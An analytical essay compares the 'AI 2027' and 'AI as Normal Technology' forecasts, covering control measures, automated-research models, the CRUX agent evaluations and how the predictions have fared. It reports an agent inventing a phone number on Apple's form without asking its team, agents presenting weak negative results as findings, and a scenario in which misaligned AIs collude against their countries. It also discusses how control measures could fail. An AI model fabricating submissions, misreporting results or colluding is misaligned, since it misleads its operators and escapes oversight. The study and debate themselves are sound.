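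Alexander's strongest argument is that the adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, the government and the armed forces, not doctors or lawyers. AI companies face little regulation, know their own systems well and can use a new model before anyone else. Diffusion is therefore easiest in AI research, which may also be the work that matters most. For the armed forces, the AI Futures Project's reply cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, over a year earlier than the scenario had assumed.

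The normal technology essay has no full answer on the military, because Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, saying it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate study. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it leaves out one of the three groups on which Alexander's case depends. On AI companies, they answer that the results of faster research still have to reach users through products before they change much outside the laboratory. This answer works for economic effects but is less reassuring about danger, because a company that gives AI control of its own research has already deployed it for something important.

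### Is superintelligence a meaningful idea?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They object to describing this as a climb up a ladder of intelligence, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and AI above them. They argue that intelligence has no clear definition across species and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more. Modern people have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think AI should be compared with people who are using AI.

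Alexander thinks this obscures the simple point that one mind can be clearly more intelligent than another even when closer comparisons are disputed. The AI Futures Project's reply borrows from a half-serious paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which applies the same objections to size. Whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person depends on whether one measures length, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is larger by all three measures. Similarly, people can argue about whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was clearly cleverer than a tree shrew.

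The analogy answers the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, but it does not show that superintelligence can be built or that it would be useful in every field. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many fields the main obstacle to better performance is chance. An election, for example, depends on events nobody can foresee, so even the best possible forecaster would make errors. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

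Alexander agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the human level. Forecasting improved when researchers found unusually good forecasters, and again when they learned to combine many people's estimates. He concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the limit could even be where people are now. In a comment under his reply, a reader points out a weakness in his other examples. Athletes still break records, but by smaller and smaller margins, which is compatible with the normal technology view. Anyone arguing for a runaway process would have to show why AI improves differently.

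In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say this exchange shows how hard it is to argue across worldviews. Alexander wrote about the limits evolution placed on human brains, while they had defined human ability to include tools, data and training. They agree that human forecasting can improve a great deal, and they count improvements from AI as part of human ability. But they claim that forecasting does not benefit from huge amounts of computation the way chess does, so trained experts with fairly simple tools can come close to the best forecasts possible.

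This definition makes their claim easier to defend but narrower. As they acknowledge, a person using a chess program can hardly do better than accept its moves, so comparing AI with "people with AI" is meaningful only where people still add something. The definition also assumes that the AI helping people is on their side. If it isn't, the comparison is little help in judging who is in control.

Alexander's case for danger also doesn't depend on AI being able to become much smarter than people. In AI Futures Project's reply, he asks readers to imagine minds as capable as the brightest humans, running many times faster and available in any number. Second Thoughts gives the example of a large workforce of AI systems doing research, which watches every training run and stops the unpromising ones early to save computing power for the rest. Such a workforce could make a great difference without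 any insight that humans couldn't reach themselves. The camps still disagree about how much of the world's work faster and more numerous AIs could speed up.

### Can people control AI without aligning it?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps to disaster. AI becomes more capable and gains power as a result, and that power leads to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop AI from gaining that power.

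AI as Normal Technology takes its methods for controlling AI largely from other kinds of engineering. For example, a bank could give an AI agent access only to the accounts it needs, a rule known in security as least privilege. It could also make transfers reversible, shut the agent down automatically when losses pass a set amount, and have a simpler and more reliable program check the agent's work. The bank would not need a person to approve every action, since that would remove most of the benefit of automation and soon turn into rubber-stamping.

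AI as Normal Technology also argues that alignment cannot prevent some kinds of misuse. A model writing a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, but email filters and browser warnings protect people in either case. This is a good argument about misuse by people, but it does not settle what to do about an AI system with harmful aims of its own.

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the way organisations adopt technology to expose dangerous behaviour early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. They accept that a system might behave well in tests and badly later, but consider this an engineering problem. They argue that testers have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals, and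 that AI can help them detect deception.

Alexander agrees that control belongs in any safety plan, and a mediocre control system helps humanity survive in the milder ending of *AI 2027*. He thinks control suits the early period when AI is close to human level, and buys time for something better. AI Futures Project's reply explains why control would fail later by quoting a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides enemies into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password is enough against everyone else, but nothing on an ordinary user's computer will stop Mossad. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about their staff's loyalty, which is their version of alignment.

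Narayanan told Kokotajlo that AI is the best defence against a malfunctioning AI system. Alexander replies that this fails if the defending system is misaligned too. He points to the worst ending of *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other instead of protecting their countries.

Alexander misreads Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. He says that control might work indefinitely if AI remained "minimally-intelligent and unagentic", but they expect capabilities to keep growing. They say their optimism about control rests on the claim that AI will not become much more capable than people assisted by AI, and add that control is easier still if AI does not become superhumanly persuasive. Their view of control therefore depends largely on their view of superintelligence.

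### How should governments treat a risk that nobody can measure?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course or not, and better measurements settled which. They see the risk of nuclear war as different because it depends on events that have not happened yet. They argue that estimates of the risk from AI are not based on past cases or a precise model, and that governments should not rely on them to set policy.

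Alexander rejects the distinction. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%, so forecasters disagree widely about that risk too. He compares the argument to one from early 2020, when people dismissed the danger of a pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions. In its reply, the AI Futures Project warns against acting as if a situation were safe merely because it is very uncertain.

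The pandemic shows that waiting for proof can be disastrous, but it is one case, and Alexander admits that other scares came to nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger point is that a policy can reduce one danger and increase another. Restricting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, the same policy concentrates power and leaves defenders with worse tools. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, with many independent defences and wide access to AI.

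Alexander doubts that wide access helps governments react. He asks whether a state could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. He also says his side does not want to ban open AI models while leaving corporate AI alone, because his side expects companies to reach dangerous capabilities first. Most of this dispute is about which danger to accept when a policy cannot reduce both, and better forecasts would narrow it only partly.

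### Is there a consistent position in between?

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a middle position is "surprisingly hard" to construct and that people who mix the two views risk contradicting themselves. Each view is a chain of causes, so they think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything. They don't claim that no middle position is possible, though they are sometimes read that way. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay for animal welfare advocates, is more absolute. It says there is "no plausible middle ground" in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists, and that either AI progress will slow down or superintelligence will make the future radically strange.

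Some views presented as a middle ground don't actually fall between the two camps. According to Belshaw's *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario*, the technology writers Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides place AI somewhere between a familiar technology and a complete break, and expect it to transform some industries quickly and others over decades. But the normal technology essay also expects different sectors to change at different speeds. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet, which is more a criticism of both camps' confidence than a position between them.

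According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) accepts their view of the economy but rejects their view of safety. He agrees about the economy because growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. On safety, he fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many fields, in ways its own developers do not foresee, and thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

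This position is consistent, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for it. They write in their guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. The reason they give in their reply to Thompson is that a firm has to reorganise before it gains much from AI, but an attacker does not. Slow diffusion therefore offers little protection against someone who uses AI to break into computers or make a biological weapon.

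Narayanan and Kapoor still reject his remedy. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who did not cause it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Efforts to stop nuclear weapons from spreading were extremely costly and worked at least partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable bottleneck for AI and expect rival states to match the best systems within months.

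Thompson combines slow economic change with serious danger, but much of that danger comes from people misusing AI, so his essay doesn't show whether someone can take a middle position on self-improvement, where the camps are furthest apart. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes such a position, arguing that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff, the very rapid rise in AI capability that *AI 2027* describes. It also says, as the faster camp does, that AI is abruptly changing engineering and research jobs, and that two or three companies are increasing their lead over the rest.

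Such a view can be consistent. Suppose each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next. If every generation makes research 50% faster, research runs about 58 times faster after ten generations. If the first generation makes it 50% faster, the second 25%, the third 12.5%, and the gain keeps halving, research never exceeds about 2.4 times its starting speed. AI speeds up its own development in both cases, but research speed grows without limit only in the first. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how well AI researchers can work in parallel.

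A person can also be unsure which camp is right without holding contradictory beliefs about how AI works. They might give the *AI 2027* account a 20% chance and the normal technology account 80%. Erdil took roughly this position in his debate with Kokotajlo. The warning about inconsistency applies to people who accept one camp's conclusion but reject the premise that supports it. For example, someone who forecasts a fully automated economy by 2030 needs to explain how AI would get past the regulators, factories and habits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

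## What evidence would tell the two futures apart?

The two camps disagree most about what will happen once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, so evidence about AI research should help more than most to tell their views apart. The joint statement grew out of a July 2025 CSET workshop on this question. Toner and colleagues write in their workshop report that participants often talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed.

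### Four models of automated research

The report describes four ways in which AI could take over AI research. In the explosion model, AI at first does a small part of the work and makes research perhaps 20% more productive. Better AI systems then do more of it, and research becomes ten, a hundred and then a thousand times as productive. Some tasks are harder to automate, but by then research is moving so fast that they are soon automated too. *AI 2027* describes a process of this kind.

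The fizzle model starts the same way, and AI may end up doing most of the research. But the research produces too little progress for the effort involved, so the loop weakens and capabilities level off fairly early.

The third model is named after Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that matches Narayanan's point that the slowest task in a job becomes the bottleneck. In this model, AI might write the code and run the experiments while people still have to devise new research programmes and operate the data centres.

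In the expanding pie model, people keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may speed up a great deal, but people remain central to it. Both this model and the Amdahl model fit the normal technology view. Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of the two models from a post by Kapoor.

Amdahl's law has a simple formula. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

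1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI takes over 80% of the work. Even if AI does its share instantly, people still need 20 days for the rest, so the project can go at most five times faster. If AI does its share ten times faster than people would, that share takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster.

| Share of the work that AI does instantly | Largest possible speed-up of the whole |
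|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 96% | 25 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The fourfold speed-up that *AI 2027* assumes for March 2027 would need AI to do at least three quarters of the work. The 25-fold speed-up that Kokotajlo estimated in June 2025, for AI slightly better than the best human researchers, would need at least 96%. Neither speed-up estimate comes from this formula, but the formula shows how much the speed-up depends on whether AI can do the last few per cent of the work.

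Both camps can accept the formula and still disagree about p, the share of the work AI can do. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan write that in a world with many stubborn bottlenecks, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts AI can do would speed up overall progress only a little. With a hundredfold speed-up, the formula gives an overall factor of just under 2 if AI can do half the work, and about 17 if it can do 95%.

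In the expanding pie model, the human share of the work can also grow again. Suppose AI does 80 of the 100 days' work instantly but runs so many experiments that people need another 20 days to decide which results to trust. The project then takes 40 days instead of 20, and the speed-up falls from 5 times to 2.5 times.

### How each side can explain away the evidence

Toner and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to decide from data between the two views in advance, because each side can explain why a surprising result is temporary.

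One of their examples is that leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress could blame the software that connects the model to the computer, and predict that performance will quickly catch up once that software improves.

Their other example favours the faster view. AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and each newly automated task should help automate more. But someone who expects slow progress could reply that these tasks are unusually easy to define, describe and grade, so rapid progress on them only means that AI reaches the next obstacle sooner. The report's source for this argument is an essay by Steve Newman, who heads the Golden Gate Institute for AI and helped organise the workshop.

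The formula shows why this second example is hard to settle. Suppose the true limit on AI's share is 80%. As AI's share rises from zero to 80%, the explosion model and the Amdahl model predict the same speed-ups. They differ only once AI passes 80% or gets stuck there. Until then, an observer who has seen no bottleneck can't tell whether none exists or research hasn't reached it yet.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out in AI as Normal Technology that people have often noticed bottlenecks late. Few saw how much energy infrastructure would matter until companies began to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The point is fair, but it also lets them predict another bottleneck each time one disappears. The AI 2027 side can similarly blame each failure on poor tools.

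Both sides could give up some of this freedom by attaching dates to their explanations. If AI handles a mouse badly because of poor software, its performance should improve soon after better software arrives. Someone who offers that explanation could say in advance how many months the improvement should take, and accept that the explanation was wrong if the improvement hasn't come by then.

### What the workshop proposed to measure

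Participants still thought evidence was worth collecting, and the report sorts their suggestions into three groups. The first covers broad abilities that AI would need to take over research. It would have to complete tasks that take people months, learn new facts and skills as it works, and handle "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, involve other people or have no clear measure of success. Only task length had an established measure, METR's time horizon.

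The second group consists of benchmarks for AI research. Toner and colleagues arrange them in four ascending levels: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting a research strategy. Benchmarks existed for the first two, but they knew of none for ideas or strategy. A realistic test would need a laboratory's code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep this material private, and a model may already have seen any public examples in training.

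This leaves the two camps without evidence where they most need it. AI cannot fully automate research until it masters ideas and strategy, so the clearest sign may come only shortly before full automation. The report suggests a partial solution, which is to time how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next. Shrinking intervals would support AI 2027 and growing intervals would support AI as Normal Technology, but four rungs give only three intervals to compare.

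The third group of signs comes from inside AI companies. The first two columns of this table follow the report, but some of the weaknesses in the last column are inferences.

| Sign | What it might show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power goes to experiments that AI designs, compared with those that people design | Whether managers trust AI's research judgement | Companies may keep it secret |
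| Layoffs of junior engineers while the company hires more research scientists | AI is taking over the engineering but not the science | People may lose their role in research before they lose their jobs |
| New kinds of work that people have to take on | The expanding pie model | Hard to count |
| The gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one | Whether capabilities are advancing out of sight | A company may delay a release for other reasons |
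| The computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard | How fast training methods are improving | Does not show how much of the improvement AI caused |
| Researchers' own impressions | Which tasks still need a person | Impressions can mislead |

The computing power needed to reach a fixed standard is an especially useful measure because it could distinguish an explosion from a fizzle. Suppose AI lets a company do ten times as much research as before. If the computing power needed then starts to fall several times faster, the extra research is speeding up progress and the loop may continue. If it keeps falling at the old rate, AI has automated the work without speeding up progress, as the fizzle model predicts.

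The share of code that AI writes is much harder to interpret. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of its merged code, meaning code that staff have accepted into the company's software. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of that work instantly. The researcher saves 32% of their time and works about one and a half times as fast. If writing code took up 80% of their time, the same AI share would make them nearly three times as fast.

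The companies hold most of these figures, publish only some of them, and can choose the flattering ones. Toner and colleagues note that the new transparency rules in the European Union and California do little to make automated research more visible. But some participants with government experience said companies were already willing to share information informally. Strict legal duties to share it could put company lawyers in charge of what officials learn.

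Even complete data from inside the AI companies would not settle the main argument of AI as Normal Technology, which expects the obstacles to be outside those companies. Some participants thought it self-evident that AI that can do AI research would be good at many other things. Others expected it to need costly new data for each field. For example, OpenAI sent engineers to work directly with farmers in Iowa during a project with the farm machinery maker John Deere.

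The report suggests checking whether AI needs fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar task as AI research becomes more automated, and measuring how well training in simulation carries over to real work. A reader of the joint statement in Asterisk gave a concrete example, asking the normal technology authors whether they considered it extremely unlikely that AI would learn complex travel booking from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If AI began to learn many unrelated jobs from so few examples, their case for slow learning in workplaces would be much weaker.

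### CRUX and the app-store experiment

The workshop identified messy tasks as one of the largest gaps, and Kapoor and Narayanan have since led a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) that tests AI on them. The project has a core team of five at Princeton and, according to MINT Research, is funded by Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Princeton AI Lab.

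CRUX runs open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, realistic task and researchers closely study the records of its attempt. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a software crash. The researchers want to find out what AI can do under good conditions, because such abilities may soon become common. But the sample is small, so they cannot reliably rank models. Narayanan told Princeton University that many teams had started running such tests at about the same time, which he took as a sign of "pent-up demand" for new methods.

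For the first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the programming. The paperwork includes security certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's questionnaires and a review. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a scaffold, which is a program that gives a model tools and keeps it working for days.

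In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple, which approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The team counted only the fifth as avoidable, when the agent lost track of where it had stored its login details. The whole run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check, unprompted, and cut its costs from $35 to $3 an hour.

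The records also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the team for one, a problem that wasn't apparent from the successful outcome. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

The result is compatible with both forecasts. The agent spent most of its ten days waiting for a reply, so the run doesn't contradict the joint statement's prediction that AI won't work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. The invented phone number resembles the failures that the signatories expect to continue until 2029. A single run is also weak evidence of how often such an agent would succeed. The experiment is better evidence that app stores should prepare for many automated submissions. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

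### Two research questions and two rejections

CRUX's second study addresses the camps' main disagreement much more directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could answer the central question of a good, unpublished research paper, and had that paper's authors grade the agent's work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the paper's authors without seeing their results.

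The method is meant to avoid the weaknesses of benchmarks and blind peer review. Benchmarks can grade research automatically only if the agent's goal is to raise a number, so they don't test the choice of what to investigate. Other developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers didn't know who wrote them. But when NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted twenty would have a 64% chance of at least one success to report.

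The two test papers were under submission to NeurIPS. One, from the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, was about whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The other, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. The alarm was meant to go off when changes in the data make the predictions less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless.

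Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 in model credits, further credits for experiments, and full internet access. The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The papers' authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

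But both papers failed clearly. The authors gave the one on personality traits 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures that recurred in the agents' records:

- **Poor judgement of what is good enough.** The agents dismissed promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented these weak negative results as findings.
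- **Uncreative responses to criticism.** AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
- **Failure to start again.** The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. It then argued that an alarm of the kind it had been looking for was impossible, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".
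- **Poor use of time and money.** Both agents spent less than half of their model credits. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- **Forgotten instructions.** Both final papers broke the conference's page limit, although the agents had been told what it was.

Twelve collaborators had made predictions before they saw any results. Their forecasts show which parts of the outcome were surprising.

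| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will a paper earn at least a "weak accept"? | 30% (median) | No |
| Will the agents find anything of interest to the original authors? | 60% (median) | Yes, minor findings |
| Will they take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Will they get stuck in errors they can't fix? | 9 of 11 said yes | No |

The collaborators expected the agents to be weak at research but underestimated their engineering. On the workshop's ladder, the agents did well at engineering and could carry out experiments, but they chose experiments badly and could not run a whole project.

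*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised experiment on how much agents help when a person remains in charge. People who worked with an agent to reproduce published results were about twice as fast as those who worked without one. The true gain was probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent ran out of time. But if such work made up a tenth of a research project, doubling its speed would shorten the whole project by only 5%.

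### Objections to the test

Kirgis and colleagues list many of the objections themselves. They studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Graders might also prefer the approach they had taken. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, co-wrote the original paper on the alarm. The team also admits that some members are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, which could affect both the design of the test and how they interpret the results. Some collaborators, for instance, blame the failures on poor reasoning rather than a lack of creativity.

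To counter this bias, the team recruited people with different views, documented each time a person intervened, and published reviews and records for others to check, except the detailed records for one paper that was not yet public. These steps make deliberate or careless distortion easier to detect, but they cannot show whether researchers from the other camp would have chosen different questions.

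The scaffold, OpenClaw, may also have held the agents back. A commenter on the essay in AI as Normal Technology argued that the test measured the model and the scaffold together. Budgeting time, remembering the goal and deciding when to stop may depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. The authors agreed that researchers should evaluate the two together, and pointed to their check with a second model.

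For that check, the team repeated the test on the alarm with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The new agent made better use of real data, but again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake from the first agent, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The section on this run gives no score from the paper's author. The check makes it less likely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures, although the team had spent much less time adapting the Codex set-up.

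The concern about scaffolds remains serious. According to MINT Research, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a set of puzzle games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings that let the model keep more of its earlier reasoning. Such a change might also reduce how often models forget instructions or lose track of a project. The team also could not properly test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited what the model could do in advanced AI research.

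A third objection is that AI companies may not need this kind of research. Much of their progress comes from improving measurable things such as speed or cost, which agents already do well. MINT Research reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite some of the code that runs the model, and that such changes cut the cost of serving it by 20%. Weco, an AI company, claims to have the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement, after its agent spent eight days rebuilding its own research software without supervision. In both cases, a computer could check whether each change had helped.

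Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much advanced AI development depends on open-ended research. Narayanan wrote on X that he doubts recursive self-improvement can come "simply by hill climbing at scale", meaning by many small improvements to a measurable score, but that he is "very open" to the possibility that AI's current limits in judgement and creativity will change quickly. His doubt will look mistaken if gains on measurable tasks also make agents better at open-ended research, and justified if AI keeps getting cheaper and faster while the research papers it writes remain poor.

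The two rejections alone do little to show which camp is right, because both expected a stage like this. Kokotajlo's November 2024 scenario included a period in which AI codes well but lacks research taste, and *AI 2027* puts AI close to the top experts at designing experiments only in January 2027, several months after this test. How quickly the scores improve will therefore be more informative than the first scores.

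The AI reviewers may offer a clue about that speed. The agents' own reviewer, a separate AI system that saw only the finished paper, never accepted either paper and found many of the same flaws as the human experts. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. If AI can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers, much as they already train models on problems with checkable answers. That would strengthen the case for AI 2027. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the agents' own reviewer recognised bad research or would have rejected anything. Testing it on a mix of accepted and rejected human-written papers, all too recent to be in its training data, would help settle this.

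An agent that wrote excellent papers would weaken the claim that research needs human judgement, and with it the Amdahl and expanding pie models. But it would not show whether automated research leads to an explosion or a fizzle, because that depends on how much progress the additional research brings.

### The metrics the two camps promised

The five signatories of the joint statement in Asterisk wrote that they were working together on metrics to distinguish the two futures before either arrives. Nearly eleven months later, in early October 2026, they do not appear to have published any.

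The CSET report comes closest to a shared list of indicators. Larsen helped write it, and Kapoor contributed to the discussions behind it. But the indicators come from a workshop held before the joint statement, and the report doesn't specify what result on any of them would count against either camp.

CRUX addresses the right question, but there is no sign that it is the promised joint project. Kapoor and Narayanan lead it, and neither of its two papers lists an AI 2027 author. The paper on the app-store experiment cites the joint statement only to show that people with very different expectations agree that benchmarks are saturating. The main links between CRUX and the workshop are Toner and Newman, who helped organise the workshop and co-authored both CRUX papers. Newman's Golden Gate Institute for AI is therefore involved in both, but he belongs to neither camp.

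CRUX plans a new evaluation every month or two. It intends to repeat the research test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no further results seem to have appeared since August 2026. In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like future core teams to include "adversarial collaborators", people who disagree with them and help design the test.

An AI 2027 author in that role could help turn the research test into the kind of metric promised in the statement. Before the agents started, both sides would agree on the papers, the model, the scaffold and the budget, and each would write down a probability of success. Suppose, for illustration, that they tested the best available agent on ten unpublished papers at the end of 2027. The AI 2027 side might give a 40% chance that at least five would earn an "accept", and the normal technology side 5%. Success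 would then be eight times as likely under the AI 2027 forecast as under the other, while failure would be only about 1.6 times as likely under the normal technology forecast. Repeating the test each year would make failure more informative, because the AI 2027 side would have to give success a higher probability each time.

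## How have the predictions fared so far?

Most of the predictions have deadlines in 2027 or later, or no deadline, but by autumn 2026 several could be judged on the evidence available. In the table, "on course" means the evidence fits the prediction, which could still fail, and "in doubt" means some of the evidence is against it.

| Prediction | Who made it | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
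| AI agents appear that are impressive but unreliable | AI 2027 | End of 2025 | Met |
| AI progress keeps up with the scenario | AI 2027 | End of 2027 | In doubt |
| Most existing benchmarks saturate | Both camps | "The next few years" | On course |
| AI speeds up research, but not dramatically | Both camps | Until strong AGI | On course |
| AI does not work alone for long periods | Both camps | Until strong AGI | In doubt |
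| AI cannot independently discover new science | Both camps | Early 2029 | In doubt |
| AI still regularly fails at simple everyday tasks | Both camps | End of 2029 | Not yet testable |
| Strong AGI probably does not arrive | Both camps | Before 2029 | Not yet testable |
| AI is at least as big a deal as the internet | Both camps | None | Not yet testable |
| AI does not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | AI as Normal Technology | None | In doubt |
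| AI does not meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest | AI as Normal Technology | None | In doubt |
| Transformative effects take decades | AI as Normal Technology | None | Not yet testable |

### AI 2027 at about two thirds of its speed

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts for 2025, gives each number in the scenario a pace. A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The assessment puts the overall pace at about 0.65.

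| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-Bench | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% by mid-2025, 81% by the end of the year |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
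| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the authors had thought it was at the start |

The clearest miss was on the coding benchmark. AI 2027 predicted that the best score, then 72%, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by the end of the year, although Epoch AI does not think that forecasters as a whole should change their views much because of such misses. The same respondents underestimated the AI companies' revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure.

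The authors got 0.65 by averaging within each category of prediction first, because they consider computing power a less direct sign of progress than what AI systems can do. Seven of the fifteen predictions they graded were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so averaging all fifteen directly gives a higher figure, 0.75. The median is 0.84. Their choice is reasonable, but it affects the dates. The scenario covers about 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At a pace of 0.65, its events would take 51 months and end in mid-2029, while at 0.84 they would take 39 months and end in mid-2028.

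The AI Futures Project estimated that, at a constant pace of 0.65, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which shifts its estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Two of the measures are less conclusive than they appear. METR's time horizon for coding, at 80% reliability, grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of AI 2027's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve AI 2027 published, which contained an error. Progress was therefore either roughly on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on which curve counts as the prediction.

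The other weak measure is uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its starting estimate in *AI 2027* was too high because it did not yet know the result of a randomised trial that METR published later. In that trial, open-source programmers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025. Because the starting estimate was too high, real growth in uplift since then can look like no progress. A comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the graders, gives the same explanation for the very low mark for uplift. It also says that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario and that company values had roughly caught up.

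The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. They had written that agents would bungle simple errands while coding agents began to change programmers' work, and both happened. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. The authors admit that some of these predictions were easy to get right, because part of what they described was already true when they published.

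*AI 2027* misjudged how close the race would be, and this error is more serious than its place in the table suggests, because the scenario's danger comes from one company that stays well ahead and keeps its best systems to itself. A reader of the grading guessed that the public now gets the best coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff. If that is right, companies had much less opportunity in 2025 to build the kind of secret lead the scenario requires, though a company that began to automate its research would have more reason to keep its systems private.

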